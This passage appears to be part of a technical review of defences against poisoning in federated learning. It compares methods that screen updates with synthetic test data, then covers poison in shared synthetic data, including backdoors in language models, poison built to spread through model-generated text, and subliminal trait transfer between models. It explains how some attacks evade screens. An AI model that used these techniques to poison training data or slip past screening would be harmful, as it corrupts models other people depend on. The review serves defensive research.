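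The attackers in these tests were active from the first round, so the results with k-means are more reassuring than if the early rounds had been free of attacks. SafeFL builds its test set only once and uses it for the rest of training, which lasts up to 2,000 rounds. Later attacks therefore can't poison the test set, but an attacker that poisons the shared model in the first 30 rounds can influence every later decision. Zafar and colleagues rebuild their test set every round, so it can recover if the shared model does, but poison can also enter it at any time.

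The reconstruction method in *FedREDefense* depends less on the model's history. The coordinator only checks whether training could have produced the update from the current shared model, so an honest contributor should pass even if that model is already poisoned. The method could therefore screen updates in the first rounds, before the shared model is good enough to recover a test set from. It would stop hand-made updates, but contributors who train on poisoned data could still get through.

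## Testing model updates on synthetic data from outside or from the contributors

A coordinator can get test data without relying on the shared model by using a public image generator, enlarging a small sample of real data, or asking the contributors to send generators with their updates. Each option requires the coordinator to trust something else.

### Stylised images from an outside generator

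*SD-CSFL* (Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues, 2026) makes test images without using any contributor's data. It generates them with Stable Diffusion 2, a public model that turns text descriptions into pictures. To write the descriptions, it uses ChatGPT to list attributes for each class, such as a bird's species, feather colour and surroundings, and then combines these at random.

The images are deliberately unrealistic, with exaggerated effects and bold brushstrokes. Alharbi and colleagues expect honest models to react steadily to such pictures and malicious models to react erratically. (The paper's appendix calls the images photorealistic, which contradicts this.)

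The test measures how uncertain each contributor's model is, not whether its answers are right. Let $P_{jk}$ be the probability that contributor $i$'s model gives to class $k$ for image $j$. The anomaly score is the average entropy over $n$ images:

$$s_i = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k} P_{jk}\log P_{jk}$$

If a model gives "tumour" a probability of 0.9 and "no tumour" 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. If it gives both 0.5, the entropy is 0.69, the highest possible value for two labels. A model that has learned swapped labels and gives 0.1 and 0.9 also has an entropy of 0.33, so entropy cannot distinguish it from a model trained on correct labels. Alharbi and colleagues did not test label flipping.

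The coordinator then keeps the contributors whose scores lie between two percentiles of the current round's scores:

$$\tau_{\text{low}} = Q_{\delta/2}(s_1,\dots,s_N), \qquad \tau_{\text{high}} = Q_{1-\delta/2}(s_1,\dots,s_N)$$

Here $Q_p$ is the value below which a share $p$ of the scores falls, and $\delta$ is what the paper calls the false-positive budget. All the main tests use $\delta = 0.6$, so the coordinator keeps the scores between the 30th and 70th percentiles. Flagged contributors either do not receive the next shared model or receive a slightly noisy copy of it. They can return if a later score falls inside that range.

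The experiments had 30 contributors, of whom 20%, 40% or 60% were malicious. They used two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Birds-525 (photographs of 525 bird species), with 14,523 and 20,475 generated test images respectively. Two of the attacks aimed to damage the model generally. Inner product manipulation steers the average update away from the direction that would improve the model, and "A Little Is Enough" keeps each altered parameter within the normal spread of honest updates.

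The other three attacks planted backdoors and were built to evade detection. A3FL keeps adapting its trigger to the shared model, F3BA flips the signs of a few unimportant parameters, and CerP coordinates several attackers whose updates stay close to those of honest contributors.

Alharbi and colleagues report higher accuracy and lower attack success than earlier defences on both datasets. They report that the method improved detection of attacks meant to cause general damage by up to 35% and reduced backdoor success by up to 80%. It did worse when contributors' data were more uneven. In that setting, the A3FL attack's success rate stayed below 20% when 20% of contributors were malicious, but reached about 40% when 40% were malicious and about 60% when 60% were.

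The test images are not meant to contain triggers. Alharbi and colleagues argue that entropy still reveals backdoors because a model that learns two conflicting tasks becomes less certain about ordinary images. This may be true of the attacks they tested, but an attacker can reduce this added uncertainty by retraining on clean data, as the attackers in Zafar and colleagues' backdoor test did.

On CIFAR-10, Alharbi and colleagues also tried real held-out photographs in place of the generated ones. The real photographs gave only slightly better accuracy, so the coordinator lost little by using synthetic images. But aeroplanes and cats are common subjects for a public image generator. Such a generator may produce poor or mislabelled hospital scans, so the result may not carry over to them.

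### What conformal prediction guarantees

Alharbi and colleagues state that their thresholds keep the false positive rate at or below $\delta$ for any distribution of scores. They base this on conformal prediction, a way of setting thresholds with a known error rate.

Suppose a coordinator has scores from 99 models that it knows to be honest, and a new honest model arrives from the same source. The new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. If the coordinator flags only scores above the 95th smallest of the original 99, it has a 5% chance of flagging the new model. In general, with $n$ reference scores in ascending order $s_{(1)}, \dots, s_{(n)}$,

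$$P\big(s_{\text{new}} > s_{(k)}\big) \le \delta \quad\text{if}\quad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil \le n$$

A rate of 5% therefore requires at least 19 reference scores. The scores can follow any distribution, but the new honest score must be exchangeable with the reference scores, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Uneven data can break this condition.

SD-CSFL's calibration set consists of images, not scores from models known to be honest. Its thresholds are percentiles of the scores of the contributors under test, including any attackers, so the coordinator always flags a fixed share of contributors. With 30 contributors and $\delta = 0.6$, it flags the nine lowest and nine highest scores in every round, whether or not anyone is attacking. If everyone is honest, the false positive rate is 60%. This meets the stated limit only because the limit allows the coordinator to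 reject most honest contributors.

If $m$ of $N$ contributors are malicious and the coordinator catches $t$ of them, then

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\delta N - t}{N - m}$$

Under the rule, a coordinator that catches all 12 malicious contributors must also flag 6 of the 18 honest ones, or 33%. Alharbi and colleagues report 17% for this case. Their results in other settings do not fit the rule either.

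| $\delta$ | Contributors the rule flags, of 30 | Reported true positive rate | Reported false positive rate | Flagged contributors these rates imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | About 8 | 75% | 8% | About 10 |
| 0.60 | 18 | 100% | 17% | 15 |
| 0.75 | About 22 | 100% | 27% | 17 |

Averaging over rounds cannot explain the gap, because the rule flags the same number in every round. The reported F1 scores agree with the reported rates, so a misprint is unlikely. The experiments may have used a different rule from the published one. Alharbi and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers can check this.

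### Eighteen attackers among thirty

When 18 of the 30 contributors are malicious, flagging 18 could catch exactly the malicious ones only if nine of their scores were below every honest score and the other nine were above. Alharbi and colleagues don't expect this split, because they argue that backdoors and the "A Little Is Enough" attack both raise entropy.

Suppose all 18 malicious contributors score higher than the 12 honest ones. The coordinator flags the nine contributors with the lowest scores, all honest, and the nine with the highest, all malicious. It keeps three honest contributors and nine malicious ones. The table shows what happens with fewer attackers, again assuming that they all score higher than the honest contributors.

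| Malicious contributors | Honest ones flagged | Malicious ones flagged | Malicious share before screening | Malicious share after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 of 30 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 12 of 24 | 6 of 6 | 20% | 0% |
| 12 | 9 of 18 | 9 of 12 | 40% | 25% |
| 18 | 9 of 12 | 9 of 18 | 60% | 75% |

In the last row, screening increases the attackers' majority. The false positive rate is 75%, above the stated limit of 60%, even if the honest scores are exchangeable with one another. The claimed guarantee therefore fails when attackers help set the percentiles.

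Alharbi and colleagues also tried a rule that keeps scores within half a standard deviation of the median, instead of fixing the share in advance. With 12 malicious contributors, it caught 93% of them and flagged 6% of honest contributors. The paper reports an F1 of 0.85 for this rule, against 0.89 for the percentile rule, but the F1 calculated from the reported rates is about 0.92. On more uneven data, the percentile rule did clearly better, catching 100% of malicious contributors against 67%, with similar false positive rates.

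To get a valid conformal guarantee, a coordinator needs scores from unpoisoned models. It could train those models on its own clean data or collect scores from vetted contributors, but both options again rely on a trusted set.

### Enlarging a small real sample

For data in tables, such as patient records, a much simpler generator may be enough. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *GuardFed*, give the coordinator a clean sample equal to 1% of the training data. The coordinator generates four synthetic records for each real one, using a Gaussian copula. This statistical model treats the distribution of each column separately from the relationships between columns:

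1. Replace each value with its rank in its column, as a fraction between 0 and 1: $u_d = F_d(x_d)$.
2. Convert the fraction to the matching point on a standard normal curve: $z_d = \Phi^{-1}(u_d)$.
3. Calculate the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the converted columns, which records how they vary together.
4. Draw new points $\tilde z$ from a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, and convert them back: $\tilde x_d = F_d^{-1}(\Phi(\tilde z_d))$.

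A patient who is older than 84% of the sample has a converted age of about 1.0. If blood pressure tends to rise with age, $\Sigma$ contains a positive covariance, and most new records with a high age also have high blood pressure. A draw of (1.0, 0.5) becomes a record with age at the 84th percentile and blood pressure at the 69th.

The copula keeps each column's distribution and the correlations between pairs of columns, but it can lose more complicated patterns. Like De-Pois's generator, it also cannot generate kinds of patients that are missing from the real sample.

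GuardFed looks for updates that make the model less accurate or less fair. An attacker can damage fairness by flipping the recorded sex or race in its own data, so that the trained model treats the groups differently. Li and colleagues measure the damage with a fairness gap. This is the difference between two groups, $a$ and $a'$, in how often people with a true positive label receive a positive prediction:

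$$\text{Fair}_n = \big|P(M_n(x)=1 \mid a,\, y=1) - P(M_n(x)=1 \mid a',\, y=1)\big|$$

For accuracy, the coordinator trains a reference model on its own data, weighting the records so that group and label are statistically independent. It then calculates the cosine similarity between the reference update and the contributor's update, and counts negative values as zero. This gives $\text{Dev}_n$, and the two parts combine into a trust score:

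$$\text{Trust}_n = \text{Dev}_n \cdot e^{-\tau\,\text{Fair}_n}$$

The coordinator averages the updates whose trust score exceeds a threshold. Suppose $\tau$ is 5 and an update has a similarity of 0.8. If its model gives positive predictions to 80% of qualified men and 70% of qualified women, the trust score is 0.49. If the figure for qualified women is 30%, the score falls to 0.07.

Li and colleagues tested GuardFed on predicting whether defendants will reoffend (COMPAS) and predicting income (Adult). The coordinator picked 20 of 100 contributors in each round, and 20% were malicious. In the hardest test, which used very uneven data, some attackers flipped the group labels and others used inner product manipulation.

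| Method | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: fairness gap | Adult: accuracy | Adult: fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 54.6% | Not meaningful | 78.3% | Not meaningful |
| Median of each parameter | 65.3% | 0.258 | 82.1% | 0.018 |
| GuardFed | 65.8% | 0.055 | 82.6% | 0.015 |

Li and colleagues disregard the gap between the two groups when accuracy is too low, because a model that guesses can treat them equally. GuardFed was much fairer than the median on COMPAS. On Adult, the median did almost as well in this test, though it uses no clean data.

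When half the contributors were malicious, GuardFed's accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points and its fairness gap stayed at or below about 0.08. Giving the coordinator more data than the real 1% improved both accuracy and fairness, which suggests that the synthetic records were useful, but Li and colleagues did not compare them with an equal number of extra real records. The choice of $\tau$ also needs care because setting it to 50 made the model collapse under the split attack.

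The main obstacle is the 1% sample, which for a million patient records means 10,000 clean records, each with the group and the correct label. Any poison in the sample would affect both the synthetic records and the reference model. The experiments also included no backdoors, and a backdoored update could point in much the same direction as the reference while treating both groups equally.

### Generators supplied by the contributors

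Contributors hold the data that the coordinator lacks, so *FEDGUARD* (Chelli, Prigent and colleagues, 2023) has each contributor train a conditional variational autoencoder on their own data. This network has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that list and the image's label. After training, the decoder can turn random numbers and a label into a new image.

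Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues, who propose a rival method in *FedCAM* (2024), describe how a round of FedGuard works:

1. The coordinator sends out the shared model and an autoencoder.
2. Each contributor trains both on its own data and returns the model and the decoder.
3. The coordinator uses the decoders to generate labelled test data.
4. It tests every returned model on these data and leaves out those that perform badly.

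With FedGuard, the coordinator needs no outside data or earlier training. Chelli and colleagues report that the method works from the first round, when a test set recovered from the shared model would be least reliable. They tested it with 100 contributors and four kinds of attack: flipped labels, flipped signs, added noise, and updates in which every parameter has the same value. FedGuard withstood up to 50% malicious contributors in settings where other methods failed.

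A malicious contributor can also send a corrupt decoder. Suppose three of ten hospitals swap "tumour" and "no tumour" in the data used to train both their models and their decoders, and each hospital's decoder supplies 100 test scans. If every network learns its data perfectly, an honest model agrees with the labels on 700 of the 1,000 scans and scores 70%, while a malicious model scores 30%, so the coordinator can still separate them. With five malicious hospitals, every model scores 50%, and the coordinator cannot tell from the scores which group is honest. FedGuard's success with 50% malicious contributors therefore cannot extend to attackers who corrupt their models and decoders together in this way.

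Backdoors are worse, because they can make the malicious models score highest. Suppose three of ten contributors plant the white square from earlier, and their decoders produce pictures of cats and ships with the square and the label "aeroplane". Honest models get these 300 images wrong and score 70%. The backdoored models score 100%, because they also classify ordinary images correctly. The average score is 79%, so a threshold at the average would reject all seven honest contributors and keep all three attackers. Even one malicious decoder would give its sender the highest score, so an honest majority does not solve the problem. Chelli and colleagues tested four attacks, none of which was a backdoor.

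One possible defence is to test each model on each decoder's images separately and score it by its median accuracy across the decoders. In the backdoor example, all ten models would then score 100%, so the honest contributors would stay but the backdoor would too. The separate results would also show that the same three models, and no others, classify the images from three of the decoders as labelled. This could expose the attackers, although a children's hospital with unusual scans might produce a similar pattern.

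Research on corrupt shared generators is limited. Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro (2024) compared nearly 100 papers in *A Systematic Review of Federated Generative Models*. The attacks they cover include planting a backdoor in a jointly trained GAN by poisoning its discriminator's data. They found no studies of such attacks on diffusion models or models for tabular data.

### Combining the contributors' generators

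*FedFG* (Wang, Pan and Yao, 2026) merges the contributors' generators into one and tests only part of each model. Each contributor keeps private the first layers of its network, which turn an image into features. It sends the remaining layers, which classify those features, and a generator that imitates the private layers' output for each label.

The generator uses flow matching, in which it learns to move random noise towards real features. During training, it receives a point on the line between a noise sample $h_0$ and a real feature list $h_1$, and learns to predict the direction from $h_0$ to $h_1$, given by $h_1 - h_0$. To create new features, it starts from fresh noise and moves it in small steps, each in the predicted direction.

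The coordinator averages all the generators and uses the result to create labelled features. It runs every contributor's classifier on them and records two scores. The first is accuracy, and the coordinator flags any contributor that scores less than half the average. The second measures how far a contributor's predictions differ from everyone else's. For two lists of class probabilities, $p$ and $q$, the Hellinger distance is

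$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,\big\lVert \sqrt p - \sqrt q\,\big\rVert_2$$

A value of 0 means identical predictions, and 1 means that the two models never give probability to the same class. The distance between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) is 0.10, and between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) it is 0.63. A contributor's outlier score, $o_i$, is its average distance from all the others. The coordinator flags scores above

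$$\tau = m + 3 \times 1.4826 \times \mathrm{median}_i\,|o_i - m|$$

where $m$ is the median outlier score. Suppose seven honest contributors score 0.14, 0.15, 0.15, 0.16, 0.16, 0.17 and 0.18, and three attackers score 0.33, 0.35 and 0.38. The median is 0.165, the median deviation from it is 0.015, and the threshold is 0.23. The coordinator flags only the attackers. Unlike SD-CSFL's percentiles, this rule can flag nobody when all the scores are similar.

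The main weakness is that the coordinator averages the generators before screening anyone, so malicious generators help create the features used to test their senders. Each generator's weight is its contributor's share of the total accuracy in the previous round. An attacker who behaves well until round 20 therefore enters that round with full weight, about 10% if there are ten contributors.

The weighting gives some protection afterwards. If seven honest contributors have 95% accuracy and three attackers have 10%, each attacker's weight in the next generator falls to about 1.4%. An attacker can offset this by enlarging its generator's parameters. The published algorithm also gives flagged contributors a weight based on their accuracy instead of zero, so an attacker with unusual but accurate predictions could fail the outlier test in every round and still influence every test set.

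The outlier score may work even with poor test features, because it ignores the labels and only requires classifiers from honest contributors to agree. The accuracy check is less robust, because if a ruined generator gives every contributor a low score, nobody falls below half the average.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ten contributors trained small networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the main tests, 10% to 30% of the contributors were malicious. The attacks were sign flipping, inner product manipulation, and MPAF, which pulls the shared model towards a deliberately bad one and enlarges the updates. The attackers altered their generators as well as their classifiers, so the experiments included crude corruption of the test data.

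With 30% malicious contributors and CIFAR-10 data divided unevenly, plain averaging reached about 10% accuracy under all three attacks, and FedFG reached about 52%. Another method tested, GAN-Filter, trains its generator against the shared model, as Zafar and colleagues do. On evenly divided MNIST data with 30% malicious contributors, FedFG reached about 95% accuracy under both sign flipping and MPAF, while GAN-Filter reached 94% under sign flipping but only 4% under MPAF. GAN-Filter's low accuracy under MPAF supports the concern that a test set recovered from a poisoned shared model becomes useless.

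When attacks began in the first round, FedFG failed in one tested case, where 30% of contributors used sign flipping on uneven MNIST data. Wang and colleagues also prove that training converges, but the proof assumes rather than shows that the coordinator identifies exactly the honest contributors in most rounds.

The attackers in FedFG did not design their generators to mislead the test. None of them planted a backdoor either, and the test would probably miss one if its features lacked the trigger.

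### Privacy and communication costs

SD-CSFL and GuardFed require nothing extra from contributors. Screening took the coordinator in Alharbi and colleagues' study about 19 seconds per round, not counting the time to generate the images beforehand. GuardFed's coordinator has to hold real records, which hospitals may be unable to share.

FedGuard's contributors have to train a second network and send its decoder in every round. Bellafqira and colleagues point out that this adds considerable communication and computing. They also warn that the generated data could reveal sensitive information. For example, a decoder trained on a hospital's few scans of a rare disease might reproduce parts of them. The hospital could limit this by adding noise during training, but the noise would probably make the test images worse.

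FedFG reduces the risk by generating features instead of images and keeping the first layers private. Wang and colleagues tried two attacks that reconstruct training images from what contributors send. The reconstructed images closely resembled the originals with ordinary federated learning but were close to noise with FedFG. This is good evidence that FedFG protects against those two attacks, but not a formal privacy guarantee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training the generators and testing with them adds computation and communication, which could be a problem with many contributors.

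### Sources of test data compared

| Source of test data | What the coordinator has to trust | Attacks tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public image generator (SD-CSFL) | The generator, and the fit between its images and the task | Two for general damage and three backdoors, with up to 60% malicious contributors | Outperformed earlier defences, but one backdoor reached about 60% success on more uneven data, and the reported error rates do not fit the published rule |
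| Real sample enlarged with a copula (GuardFed) | A clean, representative sample equal to 1% of the training data | Flipped group labels, inner product manipulation and both together, with up to 50% malicious | Kept accuracy and fairness nearly stable, though a simple median did almost as well in one hard test |
| Contributors' decoders (FedGuard) | Decoders from the contributors under test | Flipped labels, flipped signs, noise and identical values, with up to 50% malicious | Withstood all four, but had no backdoor test |
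| Average of contributors' feature generators (FedFG) | An average that includes malicious generators | Sign flipping, inner product manipulation and MPAF, with up to 30% malicious in the main tests | About 52% accuracy on uneven CIFAR-10 data, against about 10% for plain averaging, but had no backdoor test |
| Shared model (Zafar and colleagues) | A shared model that attackers have not yet poisoned | Noise, sign flipping, label flipping and a backdoor, with up to 30% malicious | A fixed threshold stopped the crude attacks and missed nearly all backdoored updates |

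## Screening contributions that are themselves synthetic

A hospital that is not allowed to share its scans can sometimes share synthetic ones, and many companies train language models on text generated by another model. The coordinator can inspect these samples but not the data the generator learned from. The generator may have left out poisoned records along with other rare ones, or it may have passed the poison on in a form that cannot be detected in any single sample.

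### Privacy and rare records

A generator protects patients if its output reveals little about any one of them. Differential privacy states this exactly. In the definition that Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro use, $d$ and $d'$ are two datasets that differ in one record, and $M$ is a randomised procedure, here the training of the generator and the drawing of samples. For any set $S$ of possible outputs,

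$$P\big(M(d)\in S\big)\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(M(d')\in S\big)+\delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy and usually less useful data. The term $\delta$ allows a small probability that the limit fails, and should be below one divided by the number of records.

Suppose one patient in a hospital has a rare tumour. Without that patient's scan, the generator would have a 1% chance of producing anything like it. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is negligible, including the scan can raise that chance to at most 1.1%. Even ten such patients could raise it only to 2.7%. The guarantee therefore makes it likely that the rare tumour will be missing from the shared data.

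The same limit applies to poisoned scans, so if an honest hospital unknowingly holds a few, a differentially private generator passes on little of their effect. But a malicious hospital runs the generator itself and can leave out the noise or edit the output.

Generators without a formal guarantee can lose rare records too. *Privacy-Preserving Anomaly Detection Using Synthetic Data* notes that most methods try to preserve a dataset's overall properties rather than the characteristics of individual records, so realistic outliers may be missing. A generator can also create anomalies. If it learns the columns of a patient table well but misses a link between them, it may produce a record of a six-year-old who has smoked for thirty years. A screen would flag this record even though nobody tampered with the data.

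### Anomaly detection on shared synthetic records

Arfaoui (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Anomaly Detection*, tested collaborative anomaly detection in which contributors share synthetic records instead of real ones. Arfaoui split each dataset among 2 to 50 contributors, and each contributor generated synthetic records from its own share with a tool called Synthpop. The coordinator then trained a detector on the pooled synthetic records. Arfaoui compared this approach with federated learning, with pooling the real records, and with having each contributor train a detector alone.

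The data covered credit card fraud, thyroid disease and two kinds of network intrusion. "Probe" attacks scan a network for weaknesses, and "R2L" attacks gain access to a machine from outside. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve when the data is divided evenly among 50 contributors. This area is 1 for a perfect detector and close to the share of anomalies for one that guesses. XGBoost combines many small decision trees.

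| Data and detector | Real records pooled | Federated learning | Synthetic records pooled | Each contributor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud, neural network | 0.544 | 0.448 | 0.669 | 0.105 |
| Card fraud, XGBoost | 0.847 | 0.757 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Probe, neural network | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.973 | 0.966 |
| Probe, XGBoost | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.988 |
| R2L, neural network | 0.960 | 0.662 | 0.146 | 0.317 |
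| R2L, XGBoost | 0.990 | 0.958 | 0.661 | 0.902 |
| Thyroid disease, XGBoost | 0.984 | 0.899 | 0.455 | 0.804 |

Synthetic records did best in the first row, where they beat the real ones. This result reflects the neural network's poor performance on the real card data more than the quality of the synthetic records. With XGBoost, the real records did far better. Arfaoui suspects that the card data behave differently because their publisher had already transformed the columns to hide their meaning.

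With ten contributors, the synthetic R2L records still held most of what a detector needs to recognise the attacks, since XGBoost scored 0.903 on them. The neural network scored only 0.100 on pooled synthetic records made in the same way, against 0.936 with federated learning. With 50 contributors, each generator had a fifth as much data to learn from, and XGBoost's score fell to 0.661.

These anomalies were frauds and illnesses that the model was meant to find, not poison. But a coordinator looking for poison relies on the same kind of signal, which can be much weaker in the synthetic records than in the real ones. A synthetic dataset that looks clean is therefore poor evidence that the real records were clean. An honest contributor can help by screening its real data before training the generator on it.

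### Poison that passes through a language model

A contributor may send machine-written text without knowing that the model was poisoned. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured how much poison reaches such text. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on data that was 2% poisoned, asked it clean questions, and measured the share of answers that contained the poison, which they call the infection rate.

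Some of the models learned to repeat an opinion about a politician, to give the constant *e* as 3.14, or to name one company as the best. Others learned backdoors. Ordinary poison usually worked well on the poisoned model itself, and several of the backdoors succeeded on 100% of their targets. Very little of the poison reached the synthetic data. The paper's text gives an infection rate below 0.1%, but its tables contain figures as high as 1.10%.

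The explanation is that the questions rarely touched the poisoned subject. Liang and colleagues checked about 4.3 million questions from three public collections, and at most 0.24% of those in any collection concerned the subjects they tested. As a rough estimate,

$$\text{infection rate}\;\approx\; q \times p$$

where $q$ is the share of questions that touch the subject and $p$ is the chance of a poisoned answer to such a question. If $q$ is 0.24% and $p$ is 1, then 5,000 answers contain about 12 poisoned ones. An attacker who poisons the first model more heavily can raise $p$, but not $q$.

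This protection depends on the attacker having no control over the questions, as was the case in the experiments. A malicious contributor who generates their own dataset can ask a poisoned model only about the poisoned subject. The low rates are therefore reassuring only when the contributor is honest and used a poisoned model by mistake.

Liang and colleagues then designed poison that appears in answers to unrelated questions. The table compares the highest infection rates they recorded.

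| What the poison did | Ordinary poison | Poison designed to spread |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an opinion about a politician | 0.20% | 85.6% |
| Gave a false value for *e* | 1.10% | 62.4% |
| Recommended one company | 0.06% | 87.8% |
| Planted a backdoor | 0.45% | 78.7% |

The share of poison in the synthetic data was often far above the 2% in the original training set. Liang and colleagues also trained five generations of models, each on the output of the one before. Ordinary poison became much less effective after the first generation, while the spreading kind kept working.

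Spreading the poison weakened the attack on the first model. Several backdoors that had succeeded almost every time now worked on about half of their targets or fewer. Mixing both kinds of poison restored the success rate on the first model, but Liang and colleagues do not guarantee that it does so on later ones.

The infection rate can also overstate the harm, because it counts any answer that contains the planted sentence. For example, one generated answer gives *e* as 3.14 but immediately adds that this is actually the value of π. Poison this common should also be easy to spot. The opinion about the politician had only three wordings, so counting repeated sentences would probably have exposed it in a dataset where most answers contained one of them. The paper reports no such test, and more varied wording would make the count less useful.

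It does report a filter that flags sudden jumps in perplexity within a text. The filter ran on the first model's training samples, not on the synthetic answers. It caught 87% of the poisoned samples when the planted sentence stood out from its surroundings, and 29% after the attacker had disguised it. In both cases it also flagged 13.6% of clean samples. Half of the samples in this test were poisoned, but at the 2% poisoning rate used in the attack, only about one in 25 flagged samples would contain disguised poison.

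### Poison in the links between features

A generator can also pass on a false relationship between two features when every individual sample is genuine. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, change how often two features occur together while keeping the frequency of each feature the same. For two yes-or-no features, the attack changes the shares of the four combinations like this:

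| | Second feature absent | Second feature present |
|---|---|---|
| First feature absent | $a+\varepsilon$ | $b-\varepsilon$ |
| First feature present | $c-\varepsilon$ | $d+\varepsilon$ |

(This $\varepsilon$ is the extent of the poisoning and has nothing to do with privacy.) Each row and column keeps its total, so a check of one feature at a time finds nothing. If the features were independent at first, and $u$ and $v$ are the shares of samples that have them, the correlation after the attack is

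$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{u(1-u)\,v(1-v)}}$$

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 patient records, half of them from women, with a diagnosis in 20% of each sex. An attacker replaces 60 records of healthy women with records of women who have the diagnosis, and 60 records of men who have it with records of healthy men. There are still 500 women and 200 diagnoses, but women now account for 160 of the diagnoses instead of 100. The correlation between being a woman and having the diagnosis rises from 0 to 0.30, and a generator trained on these records will tend to reproduce it.

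Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on photographs of faces and of food, training ten clean and ten poisoned generators for each setting. In faces from one type of generator, the correlation between an open mouth and lipstick rose from 0.131 to 0.483. A second type reproduced the false link less accurately, with the correlation rising from 0.018 to 0.201. The frequency of each feature did not change significantly, and the images looked no worse.

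The attack requires control of a large share of the training data. When Mohus and colleagues varied the attacker's share in steps of five percentage points, the effect became statistically significant above 10%. Their worked example of the strongest version replaces 58% of the training set. A small contributor could not poison a shared generator this way, but it could poison its own generator and submit the output.

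Detectors that judge samples one by one will probably miss the attack, since no sample is odd in itself. Mohus and colleagues suggest measuring the association between every pair of labelled features and examining the extreme ones. This takes little computation, as forty features make only 780 pairs. But it is hard to tell which associations are false, because real data contain many strong ones. An attacker can also choose features that nobody has labelled.

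A coordinator can also compare contributors. If sex and diagnosis are unrelated at nine hospitals but have a correlation of 0.30 at the tenth, the difference is much too large to be due to chance in 1,000 records. The tenth hospital's data may still be genuine, for example if it runs a clinic for women.

### Backdoors in shared generators and distilled data

Contributors can also use federated learning to train a shared image generator, usually a GAN, and then use its output as training data. *Backdoor Attack is a Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022) shows that a malicious contributor can spoil the generated images by adding a small mark to the real images that its discriminator learns from. A mark covering less than 0.5% of the image was enough to do this.

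*Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022) proposes FedDetect, a defence that the coordinator applies when combining updates. It flags contributors whose training loss follows an unusual pattern. It probably works because an attacker who marks every real image gives their discriminator an easy way to tell real images from generated ones, so its loss behaves differently from an honest contributor's. On two public datasets, FedDetect clearly outperformed the other defences it was compared with, and the generated images remained about as useful as without an attack.

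The tests of FedDetect involved few contributors and only GANs, and extending it to diffusion models remained future work. FedDetect also needs loss values that the coordinator can trust. If contributors calculate their own losses, an attacker can report normal values.

The small distilled datasets described earlier are optimised only to reproduce the effect of training on the original data, so they can also reproduce any backdoor those data contain. A reviewer is unlikely to spot the trigger in such abstract samples. But because the dataset is small, the coordinator can quickly train a model on it and test that model with meta neural trojan detection.

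### Subliminal learning

In all of these cases the data contains something wrong, even if it is only a correlation. Subliminal learning is harder to screen for. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". The resulting data never mentioned cats, but a "student" model fine-tuned on the numbers alone sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too, with answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

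Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model. They did not find it when teacher and student started from different base models. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in Google's Gemma 3.

A simplified calculation suggests why the base model matters. Let both models start from the parameters $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's trait be a small change $u$, so that the teacher has the parameters $\theta_0+u$. On an input $x$, this changes the teacher's output by about $J u$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. The student takes one small gradient step of size $\eta$ to match the teacher's output on $x$, and its parameters change by

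$$\Delta=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,u, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J u\rVert^2\;\ge\;0$$

The student's parameter change never points away from the teacher's, whatever the training input is about. Suppose a model has two parameters, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and its output on an input $(x_1, x_2)$ is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Both teacher and student start at (0, 0), and acquiring the trait moves the teacher to (1, 0). The teacher's output on the input (1, 1) is then 1. A student trained to match the teacher on that input alone ends at (0.5, 0.5). On the unseen input (1, 0), the student outputs 0.5 and the teacher outputs 1, so the student has picked up half of the teacher's trait. If the student had started from a different base model, its derivatives would differ from the teacher's and the result would not follow.

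Studies from 2026 differ on how widely the risk applies. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If this is right, training all of the parameters should greatly reduce the risk. But OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether LoRA explains the results for its models. Draganov and colleagues found that everyday answers, even after filtering, also passed a preference on to other models. Their result suggests that a coordinator should not rely on a different base model for protection when the data are ordinary text.

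A content filter looks for something wrong in the samples, but a list of numbers contains nothing wrong, so a stricter filter only removes more harmless data. The coordinator can do more by keeping the contributor's questions and having a model it trusts write new answers, which removes the influence of the contributor's model on the wording. This defeats the purpose of accepting the contribution if the original answers contained information that the trusted model lacks. Testing the finished model for odd preferences is also worthwhile, although it finds only the preferences that somebody thought to ask about.

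### Checking provenance and the generating model

Inspecting the samples may not reveal poisoning, so the coordinator needs to know how the contributor made them. A useful provenance record lists the generating model and its exact version, the data used in its last round of training, the generation settings, and every prompt. A digital signature can prove who sent the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true.

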